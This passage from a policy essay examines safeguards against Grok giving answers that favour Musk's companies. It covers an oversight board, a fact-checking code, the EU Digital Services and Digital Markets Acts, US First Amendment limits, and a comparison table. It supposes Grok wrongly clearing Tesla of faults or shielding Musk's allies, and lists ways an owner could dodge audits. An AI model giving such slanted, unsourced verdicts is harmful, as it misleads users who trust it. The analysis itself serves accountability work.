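Meta created its Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about posts it had removed or left up. It pays for the board through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish members by cutting their funding. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can ignore the board's advice on policy. In January 2025 Meta announced major changes to its rules, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily and departing from its usual procedure.

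A similar board for Grok could hear appeals, but Ben would be unlikely to wait weeks for a ruling. The board would be more useful if it had to approve any change to Grok's prompt that mentions Musk or his companies, and could inspect the logs of training, retrieval and deletions. It could then cover all four control points, if the company gave it complete records.

Musk's record gives little reason to expect such a board. The day after he bought Twitter in October 2022, he announced a content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" but never set it up. That December, Twitter dissolved its existing council of outside advisers. Even if he created a board, he could choose friendly members or withhold the records it needed.

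The code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, is a simpler safeguard. Signatories commit to judging all sides by the same standard, being open about their sources, funding and methods, and correcting mistakes publicly. Outside assessors check whether they comply.

Grok would probably fail the requirement to cite sources, since most of the answers Wack and Warren examined cited none. If it had to cite its evidence, readers could catch some bias in what it retrieves. A policy requiring Grok to post corrections under its original answers would also help people it had misled. But neither rule would reveal a biased selection of accurate sources.

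SpaceXAI could decline to sign the code, or write one that suits it better. According to Asmolov, the Russian state supports an organisation called the Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name is easy to confuse with that of the International Fact-Checking Network.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union can require some of these safeguards. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets extra duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. These are the relevant articles:

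- Article 34 requires X to assess the serious risks that its design and algorithms create, every year and before it launches a feature likely to affect those risks. They include harm to elections, public debate and consumer protection.
- Article 35 requires X to reduce those risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective means.
- Article 37 requires X to pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation.
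- Article 40 requires X to give researchers access to public data, and to give approved researchers some private data as well.

If Grok wrongly cleared Tesla of safety faults, that could fall under consumer protection, and if it protected Musk's political allies, that could fall under elections. Approved researchers might be able to obtain deleted replies or records of what Grok read. X could object that some of this material, especially anything about training, is a trade secret.

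None of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The omission also weakens the yearly audit, because an auditor reviewing a risk report that omits Grok has little reason to examine Grok's answers.

The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has brought two sets of cases against X. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million because X's paid checkmarks misled users, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. That access directly affects whether outsiders can audit Grok. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026. In September, Cook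 and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported that X was still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine and that the US Justice Department had applied to support X.

The Commission opened a separate investigation of Grok in January 2026, after users asked it to make sexualised images of real people. Vergnolle still treated the case as undecided on 3 December. The case concerns whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, not whether Grok's verdicts favour Musk. But if the Commission decides that Grok belongs in X's risk reports, X will find it much harder to leave the verdicts out.

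These rules can cover both video feeds and chatbots. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had failed to assess how its feed might lead users into a series of harmful videos, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). The Commission has also applied its extra rules for very large services to ChatGPT, as Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports.

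Cases under the EU's Digital Services Act can take years. The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced provisional findings about scam advertisements more than two and a half years after the Commission opened the case. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A company that can afford good lawyers could keep a biased chatbot running for years before it had to pay a fine.

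### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids "gatekeepers" from favouring their own products. Gatekeepers are large companies that the Commission has designated as controlling important routes between businesses and customers. In October 2024 the Commission decided not to designate X, so the rule didn't apply to it.

Even for a gatekeeper, the rule would cover few of Grok's verdicts. It bans favouritism "in ranking and related indexing and crawling". The law's definition of ranking covers results from virtual assistants, even when they present only one. A gatekeeper's chatbot that always recommended its owner's internet service might break the rule. But Grok isn't ranking anything when Ben asks it whether Starlink has raised its prices.

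The rule is even harder to apply to Tesla. It protects competitors from a gatekeeper that favours its own products, and Tesla is a separate company from SpaceX. Musk runs both, but the law may not treat Tesla's cars as SpaceX's own products. Finke and Casper mention a California proposal from March 2026 that follows the European model, and it would probably have similar limits.

### Limits on regulation in the United States

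The First Amendment would probably prevent a US government from ordering Grok to give balanced answers. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority wrote that a government may not change private speech to achieve "its own conception of speech nirvana". That case concerned how social networks select and arrange users' posts.

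Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as its owner's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had suggested in *Moody* that a platform might have a weaker claim to protection if it let an AI decide what to remove. SpaceXAI would have a stronger claim if it admitted that people there had chosen Grok's opinions, but it might find that admission embarrassing.

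Disclosure rules have a better chance in court. The Supreme Court lets governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The statement that Musk runs Tesla seems to qualify. But in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required platforms to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A law that required X to describe Grok's political leanings would probably meet the same objection.

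The US government has more freedom when it is the customer. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. In December the White House budget office told agencies how to put this into their contracts. Vendors may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users can readily see those judgments. The order allows vendors to comply partly by disclosing system prompts and test results.

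The order is a useful precedent for openness, but it would do little for Ben. It covers what agencies buy, so it doesn't apply to the public @grok account. It also deals mainly with ideology, and a false answer that protects Tesla's sales may not be ideological.

### Whether governments would be any more neutral

Critics of regulation object that a government with power over Grok's neutrality would be another interested party. Users ask Grok about politicians every day, and those politicians would like favourable answers. The US government also buys from SpaceX and regulates Tesla. Cook and Chan also noted that the Justice Department's support for X was its second intervention on behalf of a Musk company in three months. An American regulator might therefore be more lenient toward Musk than an independent auditor, and a later government might be vindictive.

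Asmolov gives worse examples from Russia, where the government censors domestic chatbots and has begun drafting a ban on Western ones, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A state that decides which chatbots people may use can control the answers they get without editing any prompts.

Supporters of regulation can reply that a rule about process doesn't have to dictate an answer. A government could require X to log prompt changes, let researchers test Grok, and refer disputes about Tesla to someone else, without itself deciding whether a Tesla's doors jam. The EU's fine is a fairly good example, since none of its three grounds required X or Grok to take a position in a dispute.

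Officials choose which company to investigate, and Article 34 requires judgments about what harms public debate, so a company that fears a large fine might start giving answers it expects regulators to like. Recusal is less open to this pressure, because officials would mainly need to establish who owns or runs a company. Auditor access is also relatively safe if several independent groups have it and can publish what they find.

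### Safeguards and control points

In this table, "avoids" means a change at that point would no longer affect the verdict, "limits" means the change would affect it less, and "detects" means outsiders would have a reasonable chance of noticing the change.

| Safeguard | Training | System prompt | Retrieval | Published answers | How an unwilling owner could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
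| Published prompts with a change log | No | Detects | No | No | Stop updating them, or leave some instructions out |
| Disclosure in the reply | No | No | No | No | Put the same notice under everything |
| Recusal to an outside model | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids, if the model runs its own search | No | Define the owner's interests narrowly |
| Recusal to Community Notes | Limits | Limits | Limits | Detects | Have Grok draft no notes on awkward subjects |
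| Panel of several companies' models | Limits | Limits | Limits | No | Choose friendly members or hide dissent |
| Choice of checker | Avoids, for users who switch | Avoids, for users who switch | Avoids, for users who switch | No | Make Grok the default and overcharge competitors |
| Audits with matched questions | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects, if auditors save replies | Recognise the auditors or block them |
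| Independent board with full logs | Detects | Limits, if it must approve edits | Detects | Detects | Appoint friends or withhold records |
| Fact-checkers' code | No | No | Detects some bias, through cited sources | Limits, through public corrections | Refuse to sign it |
| Digital Services Act | Detects, if researchers get the data | Detects, if researchers get the data | Detects, if researchers get the data | Detects, if researchers get the data | Leave Grok out of risk reports and fight in court |
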